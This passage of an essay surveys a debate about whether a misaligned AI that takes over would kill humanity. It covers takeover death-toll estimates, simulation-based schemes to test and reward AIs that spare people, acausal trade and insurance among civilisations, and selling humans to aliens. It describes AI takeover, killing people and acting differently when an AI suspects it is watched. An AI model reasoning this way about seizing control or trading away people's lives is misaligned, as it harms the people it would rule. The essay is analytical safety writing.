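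Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that sparing people would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and thinks it would use well under a billionth of their resources. Keeping people only as software might use more like a trillionth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient, be caught in an industrial race with one another, or never get round to such a minor priority.

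After adjusting for AIs with stronger motives, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a high proportion of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. He adds about four percentage points to the risk of extinction for AIs that actively want to kill people, and about five for the takeover itself. Even if expansion spared humanity, he expects the takeover would kill about a quarter of all people on average.

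Greenblatt and Soares disagree partly about what counts as death. Soares counts the destruction of people's bodies, while Greenblatt makes an exception when an AI turns people into software and they consent or would accept it on reflection. But Greenblatt's estimate depends much more on his 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little. One reader of his notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% in Greenblatt's calculation gives about a 90% chance that expansion would kill most people.

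Another reply to Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, partly because a misaligned AI might not weigh the downsides calmly. For example, the results of a physics experiment might overturn its whole understanding of the world and drive it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

Greenblatt's 85% covers both AIs that care about people and AIs that expect someone else to reward them for sparing people. The reader who put the total at 10–15% estimated these separately, giving about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to trade with humans who had survived in other histories, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. By that reader's estimates, most of humanity's chance of surviving a takeover depends on whether anyone else would reward the AI for sparing us.

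## Could survivors or aliens elsewhere pay the AI to spare humanity?

In his 2022 essay, Soares expected little help from outsiders who might reward an AI for sparing humanity. An AI might suspect, for example, that it is in a simulation whose makers will give it resources in the outer world if it is kind to people. Soares saw no particular reason why they would reward kindness. They might just as easily reward an AI for achieving its own goals, or for making corkscrews as well as paperclips.

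Civilisations too distant to reach the Earth might pay the AI by making paperclips where they live. This would be acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Soares thinks that to buy humans half a universe, friendly civilisations would have to fill about half a universe with paperclips, which the AI could make itself with fewer resources. He thinks they could do more good by supporting people in universes that already have a friendly AI. Buying humans a star system would take far fewer resources, but distant beings have countless other things to care about, and Soares doubts that they would care enough about humanity.

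Soares finds it more plausible that the AI will meet aliens at the edge of its territory. It might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the scans in case an alien would pay for them. A kind buyer might then give the stored people somewhere to live, but they would owe this to the aliens' compassion rather than the AI's decision theory. Humanity would still have lost everything it could have built, and the buyer might not be kind.

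### Payment from the branches where humanity succeeds

A reader of the essay suggested that surviving humans could pay, since they would have a better reason to care. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that exist side by side, each with a weight. If humans align their AI in some branches, the survivors there could pay for the AI to spare people in the branches where alignment fails. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* develops this into a detailed plan.

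A civilisation with an aligned superintelligence spends a small part of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build AI. The simulations need only fool an AI that can take over a planet but hasn't yet built much smarter successors. If necessary, the civilisation uses real planets under a false sky. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the civilisation watches how it behaves. To earn a reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a rival, otherwise leave people alone, and change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that complies gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that doesn't gets at best a server to run on.

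An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is there or in one of the simulations. If it spares people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Let *s* be the probability that it is in such a simulation. Sparing people is worthwhile when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* is more than one in eleven. As the AI expands, it will grow more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to simulate so much empty space, but by then it will have already committed itself to sparing people.

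Matolcsi thinks this plan also avoids the problem of telling an AI exactly what humans value. He wants the AI to leave people alone, not to create the best possible future, and he would give it two planets even if it spared only part of the population. The AI has to guess what the simulators would approve of, much as it had to predict in training what would earn a reward.

### Is this a threat, and do the simulations matter?

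Survivors can give the AI more than they ask of it, because the payment comes from branches where humans have won by other means. The plan is also hard to call a threat, since a paperclipper that accepts ends up with more paperclips and one that refuses is no worse off than if nobody had made the offer.

Matolcsi proposes harsher terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival or reward. In the simulation, such an AI is sure to survive if it hands power to a successor aligned with humans. It has a 50% chance of surviving if it merely spares people, and at most a 25% chance if it harms them unnecessarily. Soares would still call this a threat. Matolcsi later accepted that other simulators could put similar pressure on such an AI, so humans would probably gain little from the proposal.

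In the comments, Soares argued that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the world outside its own mind. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there. Simple counting then suggests odds of a thousand to one that the AI is in a simulation. But an AI that wants paperclips will compare the total number of paperclips across all the branches if it and its copies spare people with the total if they don't. Running a million simulations and giving the AI ten planets for each counts for exactly as much as running one and giving it ten million. The survivors needn't run any simulations if they can predict the AI's behavior some other way.

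Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Soares about this, and Matolcsi largely accepted it for an AI that reasons well. Matolcsi kept the simulations in his plan because the first AI to take over might not reason well. It might take the possibility of being in a simulation more seriously than a bargain with someone it will never meet, and dividing the payment among many copies takes almost no resources. The AI might also ignore both the possibility and the bargain, which he lists among the ways his plan could fail.

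### What would survivors have to pay?

A simple inequality, which neither Soares nor Matolcsi writes down, gives the price. Let *p* be the total weight of the branches where humanity succeeds, and 1 − *p* the weight of those where an AI takes over. Sparing people costs each of those AIs a fraction *c* of its universe, and each successful branch spends a fraction *B* of its own universe on what the AI wants. If the AI values every paperclip equally, wherever it is, sparing people is worthwhile when

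*pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Matolcsi's upper figure for *c*, the loss from a year's delay, is 10⁻⁸. With that figure, if *p* is 0.1, *B* must be more than 9 × 10⁻⁸, so survivors can save everyone for less than a ten-millionth of what they own. If *p* is 10⁻⁹, *B* must be about 10, so each successful branch would have to hand over ten universes when it has only one. No deal is possible at this value of *c* once *p* falls below about 10⁻⁸, roughly the chance of tossing 27 heads in a row.

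A deal for a single star system would still be possible at much longer odds. It would take about 10⁻²⁴ of the AI's resources, so survivors could offer enough in return until *p* fell to about that level. Soares's figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ comes from this limit. If humanity is 75 lucky quantum events away from success, each with even odds, survivors would need everything they have to buy one star for those who failed.

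Soares argues that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success shouldn't assume that *p*, the weight of the branches where humanity succeeds, is 0.2. They may be unsure whether the alignment problem is easy enough for our civilisation, but if it isn't, humanity may fail in almost every branch that starts from here. Similarly, Soares would put the chance that something can travel faster than light at more than one in a billion, but he doesn't think that one photon in every billion does. The AI's decision depends on *p*, and by the time it decides, it may know that *p* is tiny.

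### How unlikely is a successful branch?

Matolcsi doubts that success or failure can be so thoroughly settled in advance. Over five years, a war over Taiwan might halt chip production, or a president of El Salvador might legalise experiments to produce cleverer babies. He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's own career makes no sense if the weight is below 2⁻⁷⁵. Which child his parents conceived depended on quantum chance, so if his existence lowers the risk of a takeover by even one part in ten billion, a single quantum event a few decades ago changed the odds by vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. If his existence lowers the risk by less than one part in ten billion, he might do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

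Soares replied that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the point at which survivors can no longer buy a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of humanity's chances. He agreed that 75 quantum events would be enough if they started fifty years ago, because different people would be born. He guessed that doomed worlds would need more than 75 if the events started in 2024, but admitted he hadn't thought about it much.

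Matolcsi and Greenblatt have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it establishes less than they need. A weight of one in ten billion is far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, but at that weight each successful branch would still owe a hundred universes for a year's delay and about eight for a month's. Greenblatt acknowledged that such a small weight would make trade difficult.

Matolcsi prefers to count from a much earlier split, perhaps two hundred years ago, since any civilisation reasonably like ours might have thought of the same plan. This raises *p*, but Soares points out that it also changes who pays. Hardly any survivors have a history that split from ours only last year, though those few would recognise us as themselves. Survivors whose history split from ours centuries ago may be numerous, but they have many more lost populations to consider and less reason to favour ours.

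### Which AI should the survivors pay?

Unaligned AIs won't all want the same thing. Soares objected that survivors can't easily tell what killed people in other branches, and that they would have to buy, for example, paperclips for one AI and gold obelisks for another. Matolcsi answered that survivors can use a quantum event to choose at random whom to pay, so that survivors in different branches pay different AIs. Suppose there are *N* equally common kinds of unaligned AI. Each kind controls 1/*N* of the failed branches and receives payment in 1/*N* of the successful ones. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor, so the required payment stays the same.

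The payment works only if the survivors choose among the AIs that people really do build. Soares compared their task to reconstructing the past of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. Plausible arrangements of the particles are easy to invent, but very few of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors might offer nearly all their resources to AIs that could have existed but don't. Each binary digit of information they lack halves the payment to the real ones. If humanity survives in a billionth of the branches and the survivors lack fifty binary digits, they can't offer the real AIs even one star.

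Matolcsi replied that a young AI is just as ignorant, because it can't work out which kinds of AI arise naturally and which exist only in simulations. If half of all civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, a new AI that knows only this should put the chance that it is in a simulation at two-thirds. Learning the strength of the planet's gravity or the name of its maker shouldn't change that estimate, since the AI doesn't know whether such details are more common in reality or in simulations.

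After several such exchanges, Matolcsi offered to bet Soares $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. Soares conceded two points while they were settling the terms in private, so they never needed the judges.

On the first point, about the gas, Soares agreed that simulators could wait until a real species in their territory was about to launch an unaligned AI, and test that AI. Even if their simulated AIs were a poor match for the real ones, a real AI should accept the terms as long as the simulations were convincing and it couldn't predict that simulated AIs would tend to want different things. If all such AIs accept, together they control more of the multiverse. Soares wrote that his earlier argument to the contrary was "straightforwardly incorrect".

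The second concerned the payers' motives. Soares had implied that hardly any aliens would pay because of a bargain, but he conceded that the share who would is not vanishingly small.

One commenter still thought an ideal reasoner would usually recognise a simulation, and Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice. But he no longer thought this difficulty mattered much, because aliens could still deal openly with any AI they met.

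### An insurance pool among civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure one another. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to survive. If every planet that keeps control pays the AIs on the other planets to spare their inhabitants, everyone survives unless all three planets lose control. This cuts each planet's chance of destruction from 50% to 12.5%.

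The civilisations don't need an explicit agreement. Each one that succeeds only has to act as it would have wanted everyone to act when it didn't yet know how things would turn out. An LDT agent can keep this kind of bargain even though it no longer needs the insurance once it has succeeded.

Soares expected competent civilisations to recognise their competence and stay out of any shared insurance with less competent ones. People don't share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, though they may give him money out of pity. A competent civilisation would also have better insurance to buy. For instance, it might find that a small group of its own rogues had nearly launched an AI, work out what that AI would have wanted, and pay it to spare the branches where the rogues succeeded.

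Greenblatt answered that the pool could be limited to civilisations that seem about as likely to fail as ours. He thought that even if the alignment problem is quite hard, more than one in a thousand of them would succeed. If *p* is one in a thousand, the inequality above implies that the survivors could pay for a year's delay everywhere with about a hundred-thousandth of what they own. Soares thought these civilisations' failures might be far more closely correlated than Greenblatt's estimate assumes. If the problem is too hard for anyone like us, none of them would survive to pay the claims.

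This disagreement is about how hard alignment is, and decision theory won't settle it. Greenblatt guessed, wildly by his own account, that there was about a 35% chance that insurance would matter, provided that simple kindness hadn't already achieved most of what insurance could. He lowered that to about 20% if Soares was right about the risk of a takeover.

### Rival offers and the sale to local aliens

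Survivors would also face competition. An AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips for every planet that our AI turns into staples. Matolcsi thinks few rivals would want the Earth in particular, whereas many humans would gladly give up a distant galaxy to save it. An AI that controls a whole universe can accept many offers, so a rival offering two planets for one would only double what survivors must offer for it to spare people. That is no obstacle if survivors can offer a hundred times what they need to, but it would matter a great deal if they could barely offer enough.

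After his concessions, Soares still thought that the scheme amounted to the AI selling its makers to local aliens. Suppose aliens hide from a young AI, watch it give one star to its makers, and then reward it with two. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers the other. Everyone would end up with as many stars as in the first case, and the aliens wouldn't have to simulate a universe. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations, to influence AIs that have noticed no friendly aliens live within reach.

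Soares prefers to describe such a deal as a sale because this makes it easier to ask who would buy us, and why. People who say they would rescue aliens from an unaligned AI rarely add the condition that those aliens would have done the same for them. Their motive seems to be kindness, so he expects that most alien buyers would also act on whatever they value rather than on a contract. Some might give people a good life, but others would have different purposes. He therefore expects any future that comes from such a sale to be weird, not nice, and his main advice is to expect "oblivion" after a takeover.

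It also matters whether the buyer gets living people or only stored scans of their minds. Greenblatt guessed that a buyer could have stored minds run again for far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, since the AI could copy them for nothing. That is so little that most of the objections about how much the buyer must offer no longer apply. But an AI that keeps only scans can kill everyone and use the Earth as it likes. Matolcsi wants people to stay physically alive, so the buyer would also have to compensate the AI for the delay.

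### Would the survivors pay, and would the AI know it?

Matolcsi wrote partly so that a future AI might read his promise to pay. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, advised him to promise only to think carefully about the plan later, because acausal trade may carry dangers that nobody yet understands. Another commenter doubted that anyone today can bind people in the distant future, arguing that a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books will ignore the vow when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on comic books. He still weakened his commitment, and now says he will pay unless some serious and currently unknown objection turns up.

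Survivors might also think their resources could do more good at home. Soares suggested that one big universe is worth more than two small ones, since people can have more fun together than apart. A commenter on his essay found this wildly implausible once each universe holds trillions of people. Matolcsi admits the trade is bad for anyone who only wants as many good lives as possible, because it gives up several planets to save one, but he needs only a small minority of survivors to disagree.

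Timing may be a bigger problem. Sparing people sets the AI back most during the takeover and just after it, when it is still too weak to predict distant survivors with much accuracy. One commenter pointed out that the survivors would know this. If the AI would have acted the same way whatever they did, they have no reason to pay it. Soares raised the same objection about humans who release an AI without understanding it, and here it applies to the AI.

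### Cooperation without a contract

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would not require predicting a particular partner. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017. A very large universe probably contains many agents who reason much as you do. If you do something good for them, you learn that they are probably doing things good for you. Parties to an acausal trade usually want to check that the other side is cooperating, but *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* explains that ECL doesn't require this check. Under ECL, a paperclipper might spare humans because its choice is evidence that distant agents who care about humans are making a few paperclips.

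A paperclipper's choice may be very weak evidence about what agents with other values choose. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL gives humans or early AIs a reason to act differently, and thinks it probably doesn't give superintelligences one either. He suggests that an agent's choices may correlate much more closely with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. If so, a paperclipper's choice is evidence mainly about other paperclippers, who don't care whether humans live.

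An even more speculative hope is that an AI might choose as if it did not yet know which agent it was. Its proposer called this the most likely way for UDT to help, but did not say it was likely. Another commenter replied that the values such an AI imagined it might have could differ greatly from those that actually exist in the multiverse, which would limit the trade.

### Does trade give anyone a reason to worry less?

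Oliver Habryka accepts that trade between branches may be possible, but describes it as a "potential multiplier on our success". The more branches humanity wins, the more it has to offer elsewhere, and if it wins none, it has nothing to offer. People who want a good future should therefore still try to align AI. He isn't sure he would even want to use humanity's bargaining power this way, since survivors could recreate the Earth in their own universe more easily than they could save it in another.

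Another commenter objected that more competent aliens might rescue us even if creatures like us always fail. Habryka disagreed, though he hadn't thought about it in depth. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should relax, because humanity would still lose the rest of the universe if Earth survived under an AI's rule. He disagrees only about what people should expect if alignment fails. A small payment from elsewhere would restore almost none of humanity's future, but it might keep people's children alive.
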